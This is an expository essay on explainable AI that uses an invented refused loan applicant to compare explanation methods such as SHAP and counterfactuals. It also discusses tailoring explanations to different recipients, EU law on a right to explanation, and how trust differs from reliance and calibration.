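# Tailoring AI explanations to different users, and what it does for trust

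## AI explanations and the people who receive them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests ways of making AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information that a person receives about why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Researchers have written many algorithms that produce explanations. A good part of the literature also claims that an explanation should fit the person who receives it, and that people who get a fitting explanation will trust the system more, or at least more sensibly. Trust here means, roughly, a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

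Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match past cases, and nobody writes out the decision rules. Some models remain readable after training. A small decision tree, for instance, is a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that a single output of a deep neural network, by contrast, may depend on millions of interlocking variables. Researchers call such a model a black box. The name is slightly misleading, because the engineers who own the model can see every number in it, but they cannot tell from the numbers why the model produced a given output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) observes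 that even data experts often regard current models as opaque. A company may also keep a model confidential to protect a trade secret or to stop customers from gaming it, which makes the model a black box to customers even if it is a ten-line formula.

Organisations use opaque models mainly because they tend to predict better. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha charted the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, placing deep learning highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, though they called the chart notional. Liao and Varshney, in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), question whether this trade-off always holds. Simple models can do about as well when the data are well structured and the features (input facts such as income) mean something to people. Loan records fit that description, so a bank may have chosen an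 opaque model because it came ready-made rather than for its accuracy. Either way, the bank then needs a separate technique to explain the model, and most such techniques only approximate the model and can get unusual cases wrong. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, includes both deep learning and large language models among those that are often hard to explain.

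### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, that is, fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20 per cent. Nadia applies for £10,000, her estimate comes out at 31 per cent, and the bank turns her down. (Nadia is fictitious, and so are all her figures.)

Four people might want an explanation of why the bank refused Nadia's loan application. Nadia wants to know what went wrong and what she can do about it. The loan officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. The data scientist who maintains the model wants to find its faults, and the regulator has to determine whether the bank's lending is legal. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar scenario to present a free toolkit of explanation software from IBM. It matches a different technique to each person in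 the scenario, who are a loan officer, an applicant and a bank executive. These matches are based on reasoning about the scenario rather than on an experiment.

The law gives Nadia some claim to an answer. In the United States, two credit statutes require lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the technical literature. The law is less clear in the European Union. Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, contains no binding right to an explanation, but the review reports that an official EU working party read it as requiring explanations of specific decisions.

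Nadia's question is about one output, and an explanation of one output is called *local*. A *global* explanation describes how the whole model behaves, such as which facts weigh most across all applications or how the estimate rises as debts grow. If the model is opaque, the data scientist can get a global explanation by training a small, readable model to copy its predictions. If the copy matches the original on 94 of every 100 applications, it gives a fair overview but may still be wrong about Nadia, whose application could be among the other six. Conversely, even a flawless explanation of Nadia's refusal cannot show the regulator whether the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

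A later paper on the IBM toolkit, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), accordingly assigns the global view to the data scientist and the reasons for a single result to the customer. But a person's job title does not fully determine which explanation they need. A regulator who follows up Nadia's complaint needs a local explanation, and Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it and the reasoning about a particular patient later.

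### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution is an explanation that divides an output among the input facts, with a figure for how far each one pushed the output up or down. Nadia's might look like this:

| Fact | Effect on the estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| Starting point: the average applicant | 12% |
| Existing debts of £14,000 | +11 points |
| Two late payments in the past year | +8 points |
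| Income of £32,000 a year | +4 points |
| Eight years with the same employer | −4 points |
| Nadia's estimate | 31% |

The figures add up, and they do so by design. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, breaks down the model's output *f*(*x*) for an applicant *x* as

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the base value, the prediction made without knowing anything about the applicant, and each other term is the contribution of one of the M features. To find the contributions, the software starts from the base value, adds Nadia's facts one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The order matters because a late payment may count for more in the model when debts are high, so the software averages the changes over every possible order (24 for four facts). Lundberg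 and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the total meets three conditions: the shares sum to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. With many features the exact calculation becomes impractical, so the software estimates the shares.

The shares are not advice, because the 11 points for debts compare Nadia with the average applicant. Her estimate would not necessarily drop by 11 points if she paid off all her debts. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* notes that American lenders generally identify the principal reasons for a refusal in a similar way, by comparing the applicant's figures with the population average.

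A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output, would give Nadia better advice. If her debts had been £6,000 instead of £14,000, and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 19 per cent and the bank would have approved the loan. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this form for automated decisions, intended it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The bank can produce this explanation by running the model on altered inputs, without disclosing how the model works.

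An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest change is not always the most useful, so they suggest offering several counterfactuals. For example, a clean payment record would also have brought Nadia's estimate under 20 per cent. She cannot now undo the late payments, but she can wait for the year to pass. A counterfactual describes only the model, so Nadia might not really be more likely to repay if her debts were smaller. It also applies only to the current model. If the bank retrains the model before she applies again, £6,000 may no longer be enough.

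An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes. The past borrower closest to Nadia had debts of £13,500, an income of £31,000 and one late payment, and defaulted in the second year. The next closest, with debts of £15,000 and two late payments, also defaulted. Another had the same debts as Nadia but an income of £39,000, and repaid in full. Arya and colleagues recommend similar cases for the loan officer, who can look into them and judge whether the resemblance is real (perhaps the first borrower had lost a job). However, the bank only knows how things turned out for people it lent to, so it lacks outcomes to show for applicants who most resemble those it refused. Comparison with another customer may also be useless to the applicant. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of explaining a refusal by the similarity between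 the applicant's credit score and another person's, and notes that this might help an engineer but offers an applicant little or nothing.

Explanations can be organized by the question a person is asking. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) sorted explanation methods by the questions they can answer, then used the resulting list in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. For the loan, the main questions are as follows.

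| Question | Someone in the loan case asks | A suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did the bank refuse me? | A feature attribution, or similar past cases |
| Why not? | Why did I not get an approval? | A counterfactual |
| What if? | What if she borrowed £6,000 instead of £10,000? | The model's output for the altered input |
| How? | How does the model weigh debts in general? | A global explanation |

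Liao and colleagues' list also has categories for the training data, the meaning of the output and the model's performance. None of the explanations in the table help a loan officer who wants to know how often the model is wrong.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added another form of explanation. A language model that assesses Nadia's file can write out its reasoning before the verdict, such as "Her debts exceed two-fifths of her income and she has paid late twice, so decline." People can read this text as an explanation, and it is conveniently in plain English. But while a SHAP value comes from a procedure that someone runs on the model from outside, the written reasoning is itself an output of the model, and it may or may not be faithful to the computation behind the verdict. Language models can also explain other models. Paterakis and colleagues propose an agent,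 built on a language model, that would reword attributions, quality checks and similar technical material for a domain expert, a data analyst or a data scientist. Nadia would then depend on both the model that scored her and the model that explained the score.

### Where the field came from

Explanation is an old concern in AI. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Programs of that generation worked by explicit logic, so their steps could be traced, unlike those of learned models. Gunning and Aha note, however, that summaries of these programs' inner workings often fell short of what users needed.

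DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to shape the present field of explainable AI and popularise its name. Its Explainable AI programme began in May 2017 and ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website of an explanation toolkit. Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as independent evaluator. The test problems came from military work, in which analysts must decide which of an algorithm's findings to pursue and operators direct autonomous vehicles. The programme aimed to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners, according to DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A user who trusts a faulty system more after reading its explanations does not trust it appropriately, but much of the later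 research measured only whether trust increased.

"Trustworthy AI" is a wider term from policy. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and name seven requirements: human oversight, safety and reliability, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. Explanations belong under transparency. They can also help someone check for unfairness or assign responsibility, but a bank that explains every loan refusal perfectly could still leak its customers' data. Some papers define trustworthiness more narrowly. Paterakis and colleagues define it as a system's ability to be trusted by the user, but a persuasive and unreliable system would meet that definition.

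### How researchers test explanations

Researchers study the effects of explanations by giving people a task with advice from an AI system. They randomly assign participants to groups that see different explanations or none, then compare what the groups understand, how they feel about the system and what they decide. In the DARPA evaluations that Gunning and Aha describe, some participants used an explainable system with full explanations, some with partial ones and some with none, while a control group used an ordinary system that could not give explanations. The evaluators included the explainable system without explanations because it might give better or worse advice than the ordinary one, and they had to separate that difference from the effect of the explanations.

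Turek's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report a total of 12,700 participants across the programme. About 10,800 completed a study on their own, for example on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Online participants are cheap and easy to recruit, but few of them have specialist jobs, such as loan officer.

Studies of tailored explanations often report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If users' financial knowledge and their trust in a loan model correlate at 0.2, one accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the other, and this alone does not show that either causes the other.

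A standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If people who saw an explanation rate their trust at 4.9 out of 7 on average, people who saw none rate it at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1, the standardised mean difference is 0.3. By convention this is small to medium. It means that a randomly chosen person who saw the explanation would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time.

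A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated studies. With 125 people in each group, the interval around 0.3 runs from about 0.05 to 0.55. With 30 in each, it runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the explanation may have had no effect or even lowered trust.

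## What tailoring an explanation means, and the argument for it

Researchers usually call explanations designed to fit people "user-centred" or "human-centred". "User-centred", the narrower term, comes from usability engineering, where designers following the international standard ISO 9241 judge a product by how well specified users can reach specified goals with it in a specified context. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, apply this wording to explanations and define a user-centred explanation as a sequence of information that increases a particular person's understanding, given that person's goals and situation.

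"Human-centred" can also cover people who are not users. The loan officer uses the bank's default model, while Nadia, the refused applicant, has never seen it but needs an explanation more than anyone. Many authors treat the two terms as synonyms, and their definitions of "human-centred" differ. *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Suffian, Stepin and colleagues, 2023) defines human-centred explanations as ones designed and tailored to their recipients' needs, understanding and cognitive abilities. By this definition, every human-centred explanation is tailored, whether or not the tailoring helps anybody. The term does not refer to a new form of explanation. Of the 49 papers in the survey that applied, devised or evaluated a type of explanation, 37 per cent combined feature scores with counterfactuals, 27 per cent used counterfactuals alone and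 20 per cent used feature scores alone.

*Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as a design process instead, in which designers study the setting, involve the people concerned and build interactions that help users understand the system. Under this definition, a bank could interview fifty applicants, test six drafts and then send the same refusal letter to everybody, and the letter would still be human-centred.

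### Four kinds of tailoring

The advice to fit an explanation to its recipient can mean at least four things, and a bank would need different information for each.

The bank can design its explanations for a known audience. It knows that most applicants have no training in statistics, so its refusal letters leave out base values and percentage points and open with the counterfactual ("With debts of £6,000 we would have approved your loan"). It tries the wording on a few dozen people first. Every refused applicant then gets the same letter with different figures. The bank has to learn about applicants in general, but it learns nothing about Nadia beyond what is in her file.

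Alternatively, the bank can give each role its own version. Nadia gets the counterfactual, the loan officer gets three similar past borrowers, the data scientist gets a small readable copy of the model, and the regulator gets the refusal rates for men and women with similar finances. The IBM toolkit that Arya and colleagues presented takes this approach. The bank needs almost no new information, because it already knows who is a loan officer. But a loan officer who started last week sees the same screen as one who has done the job for twenty years.

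Personalisation starts from something the bank has measured about one individual. Suppose the application form ends with a short questionnaire on need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Nadia scores high, so she gets the full table of contributions. Omar, another fictitious applicant with identical finances but a low score, gets one sentence. To do this, the bank needs the measurement, a rule that links scores to versions, and some reason to believe the rule. People easily confuse personalisation with local explanation. A letter that cites Nadia's £14,000 of debts is about her, but the bank has not fitted it to her as a reader, and Omar would get the same letter.

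Alternatively, the bank can let Nadia tailor the explanation herself. Her letter links to a page where she can lower the debts to £6,000 and see the estimate fall to 19 per cent, open more detail or type in a question. The bank does not have to work out what Nadia is like, and she can change her mind partway through about what she wants to know. However, she has to know what to ask. If it never occurs to her that the model might be unreliable for people with her kind of job, changing the figures will not reveal it.

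A chatbot built on a large language model can combine personalisation with user control. Nadia chooses which questions to ask, and the chatbot may also guess from her vocabulary how much she knows and simplify its answers without telling her. If a study finds that such a chatbot helps people, researchers cannot tell whether the personalisation or the user control helped unless some participants use a version that answers everyone in the same style.

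### What the design literature recommends

Hughes and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps what a field has published. They searched the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for papers up to November 2023 and found 592 results. They narrowed these to 35 papers that offer design principles specifically for human-centred explainable AI, 15 of which come from healthcare. The papers contained 246 principles, which became 330 when the reviewers split those that made several recommendations. The first author sorted the 330 by subject into 43 categories, called codes.

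As a check, an outside researcher who had taken no part in the analysis sorted all 330 again from written definitions. Agreement between the two sortings, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers had set a threshold of 0.61. Some of the disagreements arose because the second coder knew human–computer interaction well but not explanation algorithms. At this level of agreement, a difference of two or three principles between codes means little.

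These are some of the codes that bear on tailoring, with the most frequent code of all for comparison:

| Code | Principles (of 330) |
|---|---|
| Information used in explanation | 19 |
| Adaptable | 15 |
| Appropriately simple | 13 |
| Involve users and stakeholders | 11 |
| Interactive | 8 |
| Controllable | 7 |
| User knowledge | 6 |
| Consider the user | 5 |
| Consider the task | 3 |

"Adaptable" is the most frequent of the ten characteristics that Hughes and colleagues regard as the core of human-centred explainable AI. Yet only 6 principles concern what users know, and only 5 concern finding out who the users are and what they have to do. Designers will therefore find less guidance on what explanations should adapt to than on the need for them to adapt. The reviewers make the related complaint that the largest group of principles, with 137, deals with explanation algorithms and their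 content, while 54 deal with the human side.

The "Adaptable" code also shows that the field conflates different kinds of tailoring. One principle under it is that explanations depend on the stakeholder, which suggests a version for each role. Another is that users should be able to customise the explanation. A third is that complexity should be tuned to the recipient, which a designer could do by role, by questionnaire or with a "more detail" button. The customisation and complexity principles both come from a paper by Sokol and Flach, which supplied 42 of the 330 principles. The counts therefore partly reflect how many principles each paper listed.

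Hughes and colleagues also compared the papers by intended user. About a dozen dealt with clinicians and about fifteen with non-experts, and most of the codes appeared in both groups. They conclude that the principles apply to most types of user. This is compatible with tailoring, because the principles are very general advice to designers. A designer who followed "Be appropriately simple" would still write Nadia's letter quite differently from the data scientist's report.

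A count of recommendations also cannot show whether they work. Nineteen of the 35 papers derived their principles from user studies, but the reviewers collected only the principles, not the results behind them. The reviewers themselves distinguish describing the field from establishing what good design requires.

### The objection to one explanation for everyone

Sovrano and colleagues take what they call a strong stand against one-size-fits-all explanations. They argue that a short explanation of a complex system leaves out something that some readers need, while a complete one makes each reader hunt for the few relevant lines in what might be hundreds of pages. A common explanation may be enough for simple systems, but they say complexity is what makes people need explanations in the first place.

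They do not want software to do the tailoring automatically either. A program that decided what to tell Nadia would be a second automated decision-maker on top of the first, and she could reasonably ask why it chose as it did. The simplest solution, they think, is for the reader to build the explanation. They write one step of this process as

*E*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*D*, *E*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

Here *D* is the material that needs explaining, *E*ₜ is the explanation so far, *i*ₜ is the user's next action, and *p* is the procedure that turns these into a new explanation. The user repeats the step until satisfied. In their example, a father, Giulio, wants to remove his 14-year-old son's WhatsApp account, and an automated system rejects the request. He might start from the bare refusal, open the rule behind it, and learn that the GDPR sets the age of consent for such services at 16 but Italy has lowered it to 14.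 A lawyer with the same refusal might go on to read the text of the Italian decree, and so end up with a different explanation from the same tool.

The dilemma is a good argument against a single fixed text, but a weaker one against a layered text, which opens with two sentences and lets readers unfold the rest. A layered letter is a common explanation in the sense that everybody receives the same one, yet it can be both short and complete. Sovrano and colleagues might accept such a letter if its layers followed the goals that readers actually have, though they warn that adding a few interactive features to a fixed explanation is not enough. In that case, their argument supports user control, but not measuring people and choosing for them, which they reject. The argument also rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, and its stopping rule is a weak point because Nadia may feel satisfied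 well before she understands why the bank refused her.

### What guidelines and laws require

Official bodies have been asking for tailored explanations for some years. The EU expert group that wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines wanted explanations "adapted to the expertise of the stakeholder concerned", and gave laypeople, regulators and researchers as examples. This is tailoring by role, or at most by level of expertise. The design literature is not fully independent of these guidelines, because one of the 35 papers that Hughes and colleagues reviewed took its principles from the expert group, so the quoted phrase is among the 330.

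The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under one of them, "meaningful", the intended recipients should be able to understand the explanation, and NIST accepts that different groups may need different ones. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has issued guidance that, like the NIST principles, is not law. It includes the audience among the factors an organisation should weigh when deciding what to explain.

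The EU's General Data Protection Regulation legally requires some tailoring to the audience. Under Article 12, organisations must inform people in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form and in plain language, particularly when they address a child. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The dispute over a right to an explanation was partly about this phrase.

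The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the matter. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency sent her a score, which if anything suggested that she was creditworthy, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that the agency owed her much more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a full year, so that she could check the result.

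The EU court held that the regulation gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the agency believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

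The court also wrote that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, much like those Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The court based its standard on the person's need to understand the decision in order to contest it. But the court's reasoning does not require the agency to find out how much mathematics she knows. A plain letter that most applicants can follow, with the recipient's own figures in it, would probably be enough.

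This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so if the loan officer really does reconsider each refusal, the bank can argue that Nadia's isn't covered. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. For certain high-risk uses of AI, it lets people ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the article applies even when a human is involved in the decision.

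It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, did not change that date. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties that go with them, to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. So the right already applies on paper, but the classification it depends on does not apply until December 2027.

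Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in service before the December 2027 date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps its old model might never have to comply. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The GDPR and Article 86 both require an explanation that the affected person can understand, but neither requires a bank to personalise it. One letter, carefully designed for a known audience, can be enough. The explicit demand for different versions comes from the guidelines. So anyone who wants banks to do more than send one good letter has to show that tailoring helps.

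### The argument in four premises

Writers on explainable AI often assert that explanations should fit their recipients without setting out the steps. The argument seems to need these premises:

1. Recipients need different things from an explanation.
2. The differences between recipients change what a given explanation does for them.
3. A system can find out who needs what, and an explanation fitted accordingly then does better than a good common one.
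4. What improves is understanding and appropriate reliance (following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong), and the improvement comes without an unfair cost.

Different kinds of tailoring depend on these premises to different degrees. Separate versions for separate roles rest mostly on premise 1, because the bank already knows who the regulator is. Personalisation needs all four. User control does not need the first half of premise 3, because Nadia does the finding out herself, but she then has to choose well. No kind of tailoring is worth much if premise 4 is false.

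Premise 1 would be false if people in different roles could do their tasks equally well with the same explanation. That is hard to imagine for roles as far apart as Nadia's and the regulator's. Whether people in the same role need different explanations is an open question. Asking them what they would like doesn't answer it, because fifty applicants could all want different explanations and still learn what to change from the same sentence. It would be better to give them different explanations and test whether they can say what would have got them the loan.

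Premise 2 is easy to confirm by mistake. Suppose the bank gives refused applicants either the full table of contributions or one plain sentence, marks their understanding out of 10, and compares people with high and low need for cognition. Here are three invented sets of average marks:

| Pattern | Table, high scorers | Table, low scorers | Sentence, high scorers | Sentence, low scorers | What the bank should send |
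|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same advantage | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | The table to everyone |
| Unequal advantage | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | The table to everyone |
| Reversal | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | The table to high scorers, the sentence to low scorers |

In the first row, people with high need for cognition understand more whichever format they read. A study would find a real correlation between the trait and understanding, but the table beats the sentence by one point in both groups, so tailoring would not help. In the second row, the table leads by three points for high scorers and one point for low scorers. This makes Premise 2 true as written, but the table is still better for both groups. The bank has a reason to send different explanations to different people only if the better format for one group is the worse format for the other, as in the third row.

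If large experiments kept finding the same lead in every group, that would cast serious doubt on the premise. The experiments would need to be large because researchers need about four times as many participants to measure the difference between two groups' leads as precisely as a single overall lead. A small study that finds no difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

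Even a reversal does not establish premise 3, because the bank must also sort people correctly. If half the applicants in the third row are high scorers, giving everyone the table produces an average mark of 6.5, and perfect sorting raises it to 7. But people who get the wrong version average only 5.5, so if sorting errors are equally common in both groups, the bank must sort more than two-thirds of applicants correctly before personalising beats sending everyone the table. A short questionnaire may or may not be that accurate, and some applicants will click through it at random.

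A trial in which fitted explanations did no better than the best common explanation would count against premise 3. The choice of comparison matters because a fitted explanation may beat no explanation, or a page of raw SHAP values, only because it is readable. It also helps to give one group explanations fitted to somebody else. If that group does as well as people who receive explanations fitted to them, the explanations were good but the fitting added nothing.

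Premise 4 concerns what researchers choose to measure. Suppose the model gives the loan officer the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications and the wrong one on 20, and that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision. With a common explanation, the officer follows 70 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and so makes 80 correct decisions (70 by following the model and 10 by rejecting its advice). With a fitted explanation, the officer follows 76 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, which also gives 80 correct decisions (76 and 4). The officer now follows the model in 92 cases instead of 80 and would very likely report more trust in it, but the bank's decisions are no better. If most gains from tailoring were of this kind, premise 4 would be false even if users were pleased with the explanations.

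The unfair effects are harder to measure because averages can hide them. Omar got a one-sentence explanation because of his questionnaire score. If people with less schooling tend to score lower, the bank will routinely send them the version that gives them the least information to challenge a decision with, and average understanding across all applicants could still rise. The bank has also collected a psychological measurement that it did not need for the loan decision. If it can work out which wording each applicant understands best, it can probably also work out which wording makes each applicant least likely to appeal.

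## What trust in an AI system is

One of the most cited definitions of trust in AI comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which is older than most of the systems researchers now apply it to. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, and Lee and See had in mind machines such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the loan officer could find out in a minute whether an applicant would repay, there would be no uncertainty and no need to trust the bank's model. If a bad loan cost the officer and the bank nothing, neither would be vulnerable.

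Lee and See expect trust to guide people mainly when a system is too complex to understand completely. If an explanation gave the officer a complete understanding of the model, the officer would have little need for trust. Real explanations are partial, so the officer still has to trust the model to some extent, but has more information about it.

Much of this account comes from research on trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whom one expects to do something important, even if one cannot monitor or control them. This willingness is an intention, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances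 allow. In the officer's case, trust is the confidence that comes from believing the model has usually been right, and it leads the officer to intend to follow the next recommendation and then to follow it.

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to the ability, integrity and benevolence that one person sees in another. A mentor may be expert and honest, but an employee who is thinking of admitting a mistake also wants to know that the mentor cares what happens next. Lee and See match these qualities to three kinds of information about a machine:

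| In a person | In a machine | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in the relevant area | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | The model's recommendation was right on 80 of 100 applications |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the other person accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | The model weighs debts and late payments |
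| Benevolence: wishing the other person well, apart from any profit | Purpose: why the designers built the system, and whether people are using it as intended | The bank built the model to limit its losses |

A feature attribution gives information about process. The officer cannot learn from it how often the model is right, nor can Nadia learn whose interests the model serves. So someone can understand the explanation perfectly and still lack two of the three grounds for trust.

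Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, so they keep quiet. Likewise, if Nadia learns from an explanation that the model penalises every late payment heavily, she can predict its decisions better without becoming more willing to depend on them.

### Trust and reliance

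Reliance, the observable behaviour of following a system's advice, can occur without trust. Suppose the bank disciplines any loan officer who overrules the model more than five times a month. An officer who thinks the model is poor will still follow most of its recommendations. Mayer and colleagues describe something similar between coworkers, who may cooperate with someone they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because they have no alternative. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for AI systems.

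People may also voluntarily follow advice they say they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by a similar amount after hearing from either.

Conversely, someone may trust a system and never use it. An officer may be sure that the bank's fraud checker works well but leave it switched off because each check takes ten minutes and the queue is long. Lee and See mention lack of time and the effort of engaging a system as reasons trust may not lead to use. According to Everett and colleagues, high stakes and anxiety about new technology can have the same effect.

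Nadia fits neither case. The model gives her no advice, so she cannot follow or reject it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that credit applicants can trust a scoring model, but only if they can choose whether to use it. If every lender open to Nadia used the same model, she would be vulnerable to it without having chosen to be. An explanation could still help her contest the decision, but how much she trusted or relied on the model afterwards would be a poor measure of that explanation.

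Even when people do have a choice, trust and reliance can respond differently to the same information. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system (a program built to give specialist advice) brought people's confidence in it closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 study in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Although these are old studies of simple systems, they show that a researcher who measures only trust cannot assume that reliance will change with it.

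### Trustworthiness, calibrated trust and warranted trust

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep to a *contract*, meaning a stated expectation about what the system will do. The bank's model might be trustworthy for predicting defaults but not for treating men and women alike, so a question about whether users trust it has to specify what they trust it to do.

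Psychologists often use "trustworthiness" to mean how trustworthy the system *seems* to its user. Everett and colleagues distinguish this perceived trustworthiness from actual trustworthiness, and point out that either can exist without the other. Engineers can improve a system's actual trustworthiness, but users have to infer it from what they can see, which may include irrelevant things such as the look of the screen.

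Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse of the system, and too little leads to disuse. Lee and See give a real example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

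A generally trusting person does not necessarily trust too much. In one condition of a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring their tendency to trust automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Lee and See find this surprising and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say the idea needs more investigation.

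A match on average can also hide large errors. Suppose that of the 100 applications on which the model is right 80 times, 80 come from salaried applicants and 20 from self-employed ones:

| Applicants | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| Self-employed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

An officer who expects the model to be right 80 per cent of the time has perfectly calibrated trust overall, but trusts it slightly too little on salaried applicants and far too much on self-employed ones, where it is right only half the time. The officer's trust lacks what Lee and See call *specificity*, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or situations rather than to the system as a whole. They also distinguish *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability does. If the bank replaced this model with one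 that was right 95 per cent of the time and the officer's expectation rose only from 80 to 82 per cent, the resolution would be poor.

Without specificity, calibrated trust does not produce appropriate reliance. The officer could act on the 80 per cent figure by following the model on 80 applications picked at random and doing the opposite on the other 20. On average, the officer would follow 64 right recommendations and reject 4 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions. Following the model every time would produce 80. To do better than 80, the officer has to know *which* recommendations to doubt. Learning that the model is least reliable for self-employed applicants would help, if the officer can judge more than 10 of the 20 self-employed applicants correctly without the model.

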